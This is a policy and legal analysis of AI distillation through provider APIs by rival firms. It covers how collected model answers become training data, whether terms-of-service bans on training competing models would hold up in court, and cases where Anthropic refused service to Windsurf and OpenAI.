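# API Access Restrictions and Terms of Service as Defenses Against Distillation by Rival AI Firms

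## What distillation through an API is, and what access restrictions are meant to withhold

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Disputes start when the teacher belongs to a competitor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their strongest models. According to Toner's (2026) *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, all three published reports early in 2026 of Chinese firms collecting answers in bulk to train rival models. The three companies treat this as a breach of contract, and they also refuse some customers outright and monitor how the rest use the service. How much these measures hold a rival back depends first on what the rival collects and how it uses that material.

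### How answers become training data

An application programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send text to a model running on the provider's computers and receive text back. One request and its answer make one exchange. Providers usually bill by the token, a unit of text that averages a little less than a word. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that stays with the provider, so the customer keeps only the text.

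Suppose a follower, meaning a developer whose best model trails the leaders', wants a model that is good at programming. It already has a decent general model and many problems to train on, such as bug reports from public software projects with the surrounding code, but it lacks good worked solutions. Hiring engineers to write 300,000 of them would be slow and expensive. With API access, a short script can send each problem to a leader's model, run the project's own tests on the reply, and keep the problems and solutions that pass as a training set.

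In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI guessed that the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, 300,000 solutions would come to between 3 and 7.5 billion tokens. That is about as large as the whole fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025. The research group Epoch AI put that set at 6.4 billion tokens, a figure that CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites.

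Much smaller collections are useful too. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one of those papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, producing 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Cutting off an account, or any other restriction that comes late, does nothing about the answers the follower has already saved.

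Distillation through an API is looser than the original technique, which Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In the original, the student model learned from the teacher's full table of probabilities. In a language model, the teacher gives every possible next token v a probability p(v), and the student gives it q(v). Classical distillation adjusts the student to minimize −Σ p(v) log q(v). An API customer typically sees only the token y that the teacher picked, and can only minimize −log q(y). If the teacher gave similar probabilities to two ways of continuing a line of code, the customer sees only one of them. Lambert therefore prefers to call the API version synthetic data. Averaged over enough samples, −log q(y) approaches the classical sum, so in principle a customer can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more samples.

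### Where in training the answers go

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet. Post-training then refines the model, mainly through two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose results a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct results.

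CNAS, a Washington think tank, distinguishes four uses of a teacher's output across these stages. The simplest is to train on synthetic examples, such as the follower's 300,000 solutions, during fine-tuning or pre-training. The teacher can supply problems as well as answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude models to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

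Reasoning traces are the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. For a student model learning to code, a trace can be more useful than the finished patch because it includes the search for the bug and the failed guesses. Most providers hide these traces for that reason, but copyists still try to get them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the leading developers' industry body, describes prompts that ask for the problem, the answer and the reasoning together, and others that give the teacher model a draft chain of reasoning to criticize and improve. Anthropic also saw requests for Claude to write out the reasoning that might have produced a completed answer. A student model can still train on this reasoning, even though it is a reconstruction.

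Using the teacher to clean data gets less attention. If the follower has also scraped a million code samples, many of them duplicates or broken, it can ask the teacher which to keep. The final dataset may contain almost no text written by the teacher. Lambert thinks most distillation is of this rather benign kind, in which a developer uses many tokens to get a few good ones.

The teacher can grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. A test suite can check whether a bug fix works, but it is much harder to check whether the student has translated a whole codebase into another programming language with every feature intact. CNAS points out that judging this takes a very capable model, which the follower can rent through an API. In a variant that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a second program learns to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student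 is rewarded when that program mistakes its answers for the teacher's.

These uses support one another. If the student fails all sixteen of its attempts at a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to build on. If fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions raises that to two successes, learning can start. Lambert stresses that generating the student's own attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and that another model's text cannot replace them. He adds that a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case. A follower that has all 300,000 solutions still needs chips, a base model and skilled researchers.

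### Theft, imitation and authorized distillation

Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, although politicians and companies often call it theft. Somebody who steals the weights takes a file of perhaps several terabytes and gets the whole model, without doing the months of research or spending the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Distillation cannot do this, as Toner told the Senate. It lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. The follower in the example ends up with its own model, which is better at programming but has probably picked up little about chemistry from the leader's model.

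API restrictions don't stop ideas from spreading by other routes. Some of these ideas are secret, such as a training recipe or a trick of model design. Toner notes that such a secret may fit in a single sentence and often reaches another company when a researcher changes jobs. In 2023 an intruder took material of this kind from OpenAI's internal communication channels. Other ideas are public, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that the leading labs have themselves drawn on published research and open-source software.

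Authorized distillation is the same technique used with permission. Google distills its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom models from its own. An owner can also use the teacher's internal activations and full probabilities, which an outsider buying text does not get. Academics also distill commercial models, and usually nobody minds as long as they are not building a competitor.

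Unauthorized distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or gets around its access controls. CNAS uses a narrower term, "adversarial distillation", which covers only distillation for a foreign adversary or for firms under its jurisdiction. That leaves out American rivals such as Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, as Sokhansanj recounts.

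### The restrictions

Providers can step in at several points between the follower's script and its training set.

- Contract terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, with some exceptions at OpenAI and unless Anthropic gives permission.
- Refusal of service shuts out whole classes of customer, as when Anthropic declines to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.
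- Rate limits cap the number of requests or tokens that one account can use in a given time.
- Identity checks require customers to show who they are before they get an account or a particular kind of access.
- Usage monitoring searches the traffic for signs of bulk collection, such as near-identical prompts arriving by the tens of thousands from hundreds of accounts.
- Changes to the output, such as hiding the reasoning trace, aim to leave an ordinary customer with a good answer and a copyist with poorer training material.

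The follower's requests are hard to police because each one looks like something a paying customer would routinely send, such as a bug report. Toner warns that many of the possible restrictions would probably flag legitimate users too.

### The argument for restricting access

The case for these measures needs four premises:

1. Followers draw substantial capability from the leader's outputs.
2. The restrictions greatly reduce what followers obtain.
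3. Followers lack good substitutes for what they lose.
4. The lost capability amounts to months, and those months matter.

The first three factors roughly multiply. Suppose that a follower would be six months further behind without the leader's outputs, that the restrictions block half of those outputs, and that substitutes make up for half of the loss. The restrictions then withhold six times a half times a half, or one and a half months. These numbers are invented, and the calculation probably overstates the effect of the restrictions. The first 100,000 solutions likely teach a student model more than the third 100,000, so blocking half the volume should remove less than half the benefit. Still, if any one factor is near zero, the restrictions withhold almost nothing.

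The US government has few doubts about the first premise. In a joint advisory reported by CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency called distillation the core of Chinese AI companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner also doubts that it is the primary factor. Outsiders cannot easily settle this. Just Security notes that the gain probably varies with the skill a lab is after and how well the lab can use the data. According to CNAS, a clean test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS instead infers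 a benefit from the companies' behavior, since hard-pressed firms would be unlikely to keep running such campaigns if they gained nothing. That is decent evidence of some benefit but weaker evidence of its size, because buying answers costs far less than building a computing cluster, and a modest gain could justify it.

The volume of requests is a problem for the second premise. According to ThePrint, Anthropic attributed a campaign to Alibaba that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that pace the follower would have its 300,000 solutions in about two and a half hours, or in a day if the provider blocked nine requests in ten. To deny a follower a targeted collection of this size, a provider has to stop nearly all of the requests or make the answers much less useful. Lambert thinks that fully restricting distillation is close to impossible. But more recently, in The Business Times'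 *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the Chinese developer Z.ai blamed increasingly effective safeguards for part of the delay to its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. This is a single anonymous source, and people close to a late project may prefer to blame an outside cause, but it is evidence that safeguards can slow a follower.

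How followers respond to restrictions bears on the third premise. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relays a Reuters report that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, reacted to tighter controls at OpenAI and Anthropic by distilling Google's and Meta's models. Followers can also learn from one another's models, including those already trained on American outputs. Lambert expects any one teacher's advantage to fade as other models catch up, which has already happened in mathematics. However, CNAS observes that China's industry for expert-written data and training environments is relatively undeveloped, so the homegrown alternative may be weak. The coding follower loses little if the best teacher still available can solve nearly as many of its 300,000 problems as the leader's model can.

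Z.ai's delay shows how hard the fourth premise is to assess. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and the launch may now slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But a US rule that took effect on November 19 also limits Chinese firms' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, and Reuters' source did not say how much of the delay was due to that rule and how much to limits on distillation. Moonshot fears that the interval between its major releases will double from six months to a year, but that concern is about losing computing power, not about distillation. A late release is also a poor measure of lost capability. A gap in months is usually measured by how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models of two to three trillion parameters,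 roughly the size planned for GLM-5.5. Even if the gap is measured well, the value of each month depends on what the leader does with it, such as training the next model or taking longer to test the current one.

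## Terms that forbid training competing models, and whether a court would enforce them

A rival AI firm that opens an account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google agrees not to train a competing model on the answers it gets. If courts enforced that promise, the provider could win damages over a distilled model or perhaps stop its sale, even if the rival had already saved the data. Otherwise, the provider would mainly be limited to closing accounts.

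### What the customer promises

OpenAI has separate contracts for individuals and businesses. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), for ChatGPT and other consumer services, forbid using output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". They also forbid individuals from extracting output automatically or getting around rate limits, and require them to register with accurate information. The *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban on developing competing models.

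OpenAI's business contract, which covers the API, repeats the ban with two exceptions. In the May 2025 version, customers may train models that sort or classify data, provided they don't share those models, and may customize OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. The contract also forbids reselling account access or trading API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. A later version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms.

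Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid business customers from building a competing product or service, which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The full clause, which ConductAtlas reproduces, also forbids duplicating the service or helping anyone else do any of these things. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) collects the wording that Google and several other developers had in force in early 2025.

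| Terms | What the customer may not do | Who owns the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, consumer, January 2026 | Develop models that compete with OpenAI | The customer |
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | The same, except for private classifiers and OpenAI's own customization tools | The customer |
| Anthropic, commercial, June 2025 | Build competing products, train competing models or resell access without approval | The customer, if it complies with the terms |
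| Google, Gemini API, February 2025 | Develop models that compete with Google's services | Google claims no ownership |

Microsoft's consumer terms of July 2024 were broader, barring customers from using its AI services, or data from them, to train or improve any other AI service, even indirectly. Meta had a similar ban for Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, but dropped it with Llama 3.1 and asked only that derived models carry the Llama name. DeepSeek went further, releasing R1 under an open license and expressly allowing others to distill it.

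OpenAI assigns the customer whatever rights it has in the output, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows that clause still in place in August 2026. Anthropic does the same if the customer complies with its terms, and ConductAtlas also records that clause. So a rival can own 300,000 coding solutions and still have promised not to train its model on them.

OpenAI sets no fixed penalty for breaking the promise not to train competing models. Its stated response is to suspend or end access, and Anthropic can suspend service without liability, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Under OpenAI's May 2025 business contract, a customer that breaks the restrictions can owe lost profits, which the contract rules out for most other breaches. The customer's total liability is capped at what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, unless it was grossly negligent or acted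 willfully.

At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the coding follower would have paid $45,000 to $112,500 for its 3 to 7.5 billion tokens. Under the cap, it would owe at most the same amount again in damages. To recover more, OpenAI would have to prove willful misconduct, and evidence of false names and disguised traffic would help.

### Who counts as a competitor

OpenAI does not define "compete", and the word is hard to apply to anything smaller than a rival chatbot. Suppose a retailer uses an OpenAI model to label 50,000 customer reviews as positive or negative, then trains a small classifier on the labels. OpenAI's exception covers this if the retailer keeps the classifier in-house. If the retailer sells the classifier, the exception no longer applies, and whether the terms forbid the training depends on whether a review classifier competes with a general model that can also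 classify reviews, as almost any text tool would on a broad reading of "compete".

Anthropic is more permissive about small tools but less consistent. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows sentiment analysis, summarization and search tools, and prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. But the page also prohibits using outputs as "training targets", and the retailer's labels are training targets because its classifier learns to reproduce them. The page also prohibits training any model without written permission, which would make the list of allowed tools pointless. A court would probably side with the retailer, since courts tend to read an unclear standard contract against the company that drafted it.

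These clauses make no exception for universities. In 2023, Stanford researchers built a small model called Alpaca from Meta's Llama and answers from ChatGPT. OpenAI's clause applies to models that compete with its own, and people can use a free chatbot in place of a paid one, so OpenAI could object even though Stanford was not selling Alpaca. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, claiming that the researchers had distilled the companies' models.

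Anthropic's terms are harder to enforce against a developer who downloads Claude's answers from public websites and never opens an Anthropic account, because a contract binds the people who made it and this developer has agreed to nothing. A user who posted the answers to help a rival may have broken the terms, but most people who post a chatbot's answers have no such purpose. In a 2024 case, *Meta v. Bright Data*, a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim over Facebook and Instagram posts because the scraper, Bright Data, could collect them without logging in.

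The same gap appears when a developer uses a distilled model to train another. If developer A secretly trains a model on Claude's outputs and publishes the weights, developer B can generate millions of answers from A's model on its own hardware. A could be liable for breaching Anthropic's terms, but B, which has no agreement with Anthropic, keeps its data. Microsoft's ban on indirect training would, as written, cover more of this chain, but only for people who had accepted Microsoft's terms.

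### Copyright in the answers

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, think most terms that forbid training competing models would be hard to enforce in court. They first argue that the provider has no copyright in its model's answers. Copyright would protect the provider even against people who downloaded the answers from the web and never agreed to the terms.

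US copyright protects only works with a human author. In 2023 guidance, the Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright in the style of Shakespeare, the machine determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no human author. A federal trial court reached the same conclusion that year about a picture made entirely by a machine, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in March 2025. If anyone has a copyright in a model's answer, it is more likely to be a user who wrote an unusually creative prompt than the company that runs the model.

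A provider might reply that its staff shaped the model's style and judgment through months of deliberate training. Henderson and Lemley consider that control too remote, because nobody at the company picks the individual weights or the words of a given answer. Anthropic's conditional assignment doesn't help much either. A customer who breaches the terms may never receive Anthropic's rights in the output, but copyright probably doesn't cover that output anyway. The argument about answers seems strong. Their parallel argument about weights matters more for downloadable models, since a distiller using an API never copies the weights.

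### Breach of contract

A provider suing for breach of contract should find it easy to show that an API customer accepted its terms. US courts generally enforce terms that a user agrees to by clicking, and generally refuse to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. A notice beside a sign-in button falls in between. When Henderson and Lemley looked, ChatGPT relied on such a notice, while Anthropic required acceptance before anyone could open a Claude account. OpenAI's business customers click "I agree" or accept an order form. A distiller that opens many accounts this way accepts the terms each time, but the provider still has to prove who accepted them. If a reseller opened the accounts, the provider must also show that the reseller was acting for the distiller.

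Proving that a rival trained on the answers is harder. A provider can see in its logs that someone requested 300,000 coding solutions, but not whether another company used them for training. If a student model's output identifies it as Claude, that suggests distillation, but the model could have learned this from the many Claude answers on the public internet. The best evidence would be the rival's own training files, but China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

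Then the provider has to put a figure on its loss. It received its normal fee for every exchange, so its loss is the later sales that went to the rival. A court would need to separate the sales due to the copied answers from those due to the rival's own engineers and chips, and outside researchers can't settle how much distillation contributes. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a 2024 case about posts scraped from the social network X, the court held that X could not show an injury from the copying of posts it did not own. A court may likewise find that an AI company that gives away the rights to its output can't show an injury when that output is copied.

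A court order might be more useful than damages. OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration but keeps the right to ask a court to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". That right fits a case where a rival is still collecting the model's answers, but fits less well once the rival has closed its accounts and is selling a finished model, because running that model does not use OpenAI's service.

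### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Henderson and Lemley rely mainly on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including contract law. Congress decided what copyright should protect and what should stay free for everyone to use. Henderson and Lemley argue that a company would be writing its own copyright law if it could regain control of uncopyrightable text by posting terms on a website.

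Preemption takes two forms. The first is express preemption under section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state-law rights equivalent to the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. Section 301 can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Most courts ask whether the state claim requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, but they disagree about whether a contract supplies one. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that it does because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. Many courts have followed that decision.

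The appeals court in New York ruled the other way in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which runs a website of song lyrics transcribed by its users, accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court found that its contract claim amounted to control over copying, which is governed by copyright law. Henderson and Lemley call this almost exactly the distillation scenario, in which a company without copyright in the text uses its terms to control what others make from it.

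Under the broader doctrine of conflict preemption, a court will not enforce a contract if doing so would defeat the purposes of federal law. Judge William Alsup applied this doctrine against X in the Bright Data case. He objected that X was claiming a right to exclude others from posts that belonged to its users, that its terms would eliminate the fair use defense, and that they would restrict material Congress had left in the public domain. Henderson and Lemley think all three objections apply to a ban on training. Users own the model's answers, the answers are mostly uncopyrightable, and AI companies themselves rely on fair use to train on other people's writing.

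The analogy is weaker for API customers than for people browsing a website. Bright Data scraped public posts, whereas the coding follower opens an account, pays for each token and receives answers that nobody else has seen. Alsup expressly set aside negotiated contracts between sophisticated parties, and Henderson and Lemley accept that a promise to pay often saves a contract from express preemption. An OpenAI enterprise customer with its own lawyers looks much more like a party to a real bargain than a visitor to X does. But the disputed clause bans competition, which is harder to defend than a promise to pay, and most API customers accept the standard terms without negotiating.

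An earlier scraping case also suggests that terms of service can be enforced. LinkedIn spent years trying to stop a data company called hiQ from collecting its members' public profiles. It largely failed under computer-hacking law, but in November 2022 a California court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment, which is a meaningful remedy against a small American company but would hardly deter Alibaba.

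OpenAI's terms also select California law and the courts of San Francisco, which fall under the Ninth Circuit, where Henderson and Lemley think preemption may be gaining acceptance. But a claim for damages would normally go to an arbitrator first. The arbitrator's decision would set no precedent, so OpenAI could test the clause against a customer without risking a public ruling that undermines it for the whole industry. This weakens one of their practical points, that companies will avoid enforcing their terms for fear of setting an unfavorable precedent. Arbitration helps only against a defendant that accepted the terms and can be made to pay.

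Henderson and Lemley seem right that a ban on training is the most vulnerable clause, but they are less convincing when they treat a paying API customer like a web scraper. The ordinary promises that accompany the ban, such as not giving a false name, trading API keys or dodging rate limits, are probably much easier to enforce because they have little to do with copying text, and a determined distiller usually has to break them anyway.

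### Competition law as a defense

A defendant could also argue that the clause illegally restrains competition. US law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers, and courts have repeatedly refused to treat blocked scraping as an antitrust violation. Courts are more suspicious when a company will deal only with customers who agree not to compete. In 2024 a California court allowed a case to proceed in which LinkedIn had allegedly given better API access to firms that signed noncompetition agreements. Copyright law has a similar doctrine, called misuse. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program whose license barred customers from making a competing product for 99 years.

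Henderson and Lemley consider clauses that forbid training competing models anticompetitive on their face, and note that California voids many noncompete agreements outright. Since 2020, however, the California Supreme Court has applied a more lenient test to restraints between businesses, weighing their harm against their benefits. A distiller would have to show real harm to the market, which is difficult while several developers sell models of similar strength, because a distiller refused by Anthropic could go to Google.

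Competition law threatens a provider's lawsuit more than its ability to restrict access. A rival that successfully raised a competition-law defense could escape damages for having trained a competing model, but the provider could still close the rival's account and refuse to sell to it again.

### Trade secrets, hacking and fraud

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider's hidden reasoning traces could qualify, and its model's overall behavior might too. But federal law expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. Buying answers and training on them closely resembles reverse engineering. OpenAI's business contract also complicates the claim because it treats the customer's inputs and outputs as the customer's confidential information. The provider would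 have to argue that the secret is something other than the text it sold.

A developer's best reply to a reverse-engineering defense is that the distiller lied to get access. Federal trade secret law counts misrepresentation among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, so using a false identity may make the reverse engineering unlawful. Scale can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Henderson and Lemley are right that a boilerplate ban on reverse engineering is a weak basis for a trade secret claim, and courts disagree about whether to enforce such bans. The claim would be hard to win against a distiller that bought its answers openly, but stronger against one that used thousands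 of fake accounts.

For years, companies used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, against people who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court stopped most of that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a person does not exceed authorized access merely by misusing information they were entitled to see. A customer with a valid account who trains a model on the API's answers therefore probably does not violate the Act.

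In 2016, the Ninth Circuit found that Power Ventures had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it by letter to stop and blocked its internet addresses. An AI developer that had banned a rival could make the same claim if the rival returned through accounts under other names. The rival would answer that the service is open to the public and that each new account received valid permission. This question is harder to decide than a simple breach of the terms, and a provider that wants to preserve the claim should revoke access explicitly.

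AI providers have the easiest case when credentials are stolen. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had taken API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images. The claims included computer fraud and racketeering, and the court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Although the suit was not about distillation, it shows that an AI provider can use a US court to disrupt a resale business before collecting any damages or identifying every defendant. Much of Microsoft's theory would not apply to a reseller that pays for its own accounts under false names, because that reseller has not stolen any keys.

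Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property through material lies sent over electronic networks. A distiller that opens fake accounts is telling such lies. Although the distiller has paid full price, the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors need not prove that a defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss. They must still show that the scheme aimed to obtain property. It is unsettled whether a model's answers count as property, and the argument that they do is harder to make when the provider has disclaimed any rights in them. Only the government can prosecute wire fraud, but a company can allege it in a civil racketeering suit. The company must then prove a pattern of crimes and an injury to its business, so it again faces the problem of measuring its loss.

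### Why nobody appears to have sued

As of early December 2026, no model developer is publicly known to have sued a company it accuses of distilling its models, though a confidential arbitration could have escaped notice. Henderson and Lemley found no such lawsuits in 2025 either. Public accusations have become more common since then. At the end of September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot. In June, a Chinese expert accused Anthropic in the state newspaper Global Times of using "litigation" to protect a monopoly, but the article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), describes a letter and a blog post, not a court case.

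The lack of lawsuits could mean that the law is weak, but it could also have a simpler explanation, since the most prominent potential defendants are in China. A customer that accepts OpenAI's terms agrees to arbitration and to the courts of San Francisco, which makes it easier to bring a claim. But the account may be in the name of a reseller or a fictitious person. To sue the parent company, the provider must link it to the accounts or persuade a court that the company deliberately aimed its conduct at the United States. The provider must also serve the legal papers through official channels in China, which can take many months.

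A plaintiff that won damages would still have to collect them. Chinese courts have enforced some US judgments since 2017, but no treaty obliges them to, and they can refuse on grounds of public policy. Arbitration gives OpenAI a somewhat better route, because China and the United States have both joined the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. The Convention also has a public policy exception, however, and a Chinese court might well use it to protect a national AI champion. Alibaba has a stock market listing and cloud business in the United States, so a winning plaintiff could look for assets there. A young company such as Moonshot probably has far fewer assets that a US court could reach.

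Distance cannot explain why OpenAI has not sued xAI, though. Musk admits that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and xAI is an American company with money and a large physical presence, so OpenAI would have little trouble serving it with a complaint. If OpenAI expected the clause to bring a large award, xAI would be an obvious company to sue. OpenAI may have other reasons to hold back, including the parties' existing legal battles and how little an admission of some distillation reveals about damages. Still, the lack of a suit against xAI is better evidence for Henderson and Lemley's view than the lack of suits against Chinese firms.

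### The charge of hypocrisy

A leading AI company that sued over distillation would also invite an embarrassing defense, because these companies trained their own models on enormous amounts of internet text, much of it copyrighted, without asking permission. Henderson and Lemley find it hypocritical to defend that as fair use and then forbid others to learn from the result. They point out that companies reportedly trained on YouTube videos despite YouTube's terms, while Google did little to stop them. If courts enforce website terms against distillation, they should also enforce a newspaper's "do not train" clause against OpenAI.

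Chinese critics make the same point in geopolitical terms. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that Anthropic's complaints were an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In July 2026, days after Washington threatened sanctions, Beijing accused American companies of training their models on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*, 2026). The accusation makes it harder to present distillation as something only Chinese companies do, though it doesn't help a court decide whether a particular customer broke a contract.

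Anthropic's partial reply is that a distiller uses Anthropic's investment to build a direct competitor, and that the student model may lack Claude's safety measures. Courts do consider direct competition. In February 2025 a Delaware judge rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival research tool. The argument is that a distilled coding model is meant to replace its teacher model, whereas a general chatbot trained on millions of books doesn't replace any particular book.

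But Westlaw's editors wrote the material that Ross used, so Westlaw had a copyright to enforce. AI companies probably have no copyright in their models' output. In June 2025 Judge Alsup, who had ruled against X, held that Anthropic's training on lawfully bought books was fair use. He compared the authors' worry about competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. That reasoning helps Anthropic when authors sue it, but could weaken its case against a rival that trained on its models' output. He did not excuse Anthropic's collection of pirated books, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement. AI companies have a stronger case against deception, such as false names and evaded bans, than against learning from their work.

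### What the terms do without a court

OpenAI's business contract lets it respond to violations on its own. It must give the customer thirty days to fix a breach before formally terminating the contract, but it can suspend access as soon as the customer violates the agreement, without notice if necessary. When it closes an account for cause, it may keep the offending prompts and answers. It may also share information about them when reasonably necessary to protect its service or other people. This gives OpenAI a contractual basis for warning another provider or the government, and makes it harder for the customer to claim that OpenAI broke its confidentiality promises.

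The terms also deter some companies from distillation. A firm with American customers, investors and lawyers may prefer to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people often feel bound by contracts that no court would enforce. They also cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained on ChatGPT's output, an allegation Google denied. This deterrence works best on people who care about the rules, including academics whose work threatens nobody, and it evidently did not stop xAI.

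A rival that intends to distill despite the ban can't openly buy access for that purpose. It needs false names, intermediaries or a cover story, each of which leaves evidence that it knew it was breaking the rules. That evidence could lift the cap on damages in OpenAI's contract or support a fraud charge, and governments can cite it when they consider sanctions. A firm in Beijing that expects none of these consequences will still send its requests, and the provider then has to distinguish them from those of ordinary customers.

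## Refusing service to rivals and to Chinese-controlled companies

A provider that refuses to sell to a rival has to know who the customer is, but it doesn't have to prove what the customer did with the model's answers. The refusal stops the rival's engineers from distilling the model, but it also stops their colleagues from using it to fix a web page or translate a letter.

Providers have refused service to particular rivals, to whole countries, and to companies based in those countries. Anthropic refused nearly everyone access to at least one new model.

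### Cutting off a named rival

In early June 2025, Anthropic cut most of its supply of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to Windsurf, a startup that makes a programming tool. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason, saying it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would hurt other companies too.

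Windsurf could not buy enough Claude capacity elsewhere to meet demand, but users with their own Anthropic API keys could still use Claude inside Windsurf. This gap matters because a coding tool may see its users' prompts, the model's answers and which suggestions the users keep. If OpenAI had owned Windsurf, OpenAI might have obtained a large stock of Claude's answers without sending any prompts itself. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to prevent this. The deal fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software.

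Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on August 1, 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. It called this "a direct violation" of its terms, as Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy*. OpenAI said it had been doing standard benchmarking and safety work. Its spokesperson called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

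In these accounts, Anthropic does not accuse OpenAI of training on Claude's answers. But a rival can learn just by comparing Claude with its own model. If Claude fixes thirty bugs that the rival's model cannot, the rival's engineers know what to work on next. Refusing service prevents such comparisons, which a ban on training would still allow.

Anthropic said it would keep API access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. Such an exception is sensible because outsiders need a way to check a company's claims about its model, and it need not give them much data. Running a benchmark of 500 problems five times takes 2,500 exchanges, less than 1 percent of the coding follower's 300,000. However, the Shanghai researchers who trained a model on answers from OpenAI's o1 needed only about 5,000 of them, so a generous testing allowance could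 still give a rival useful training data.

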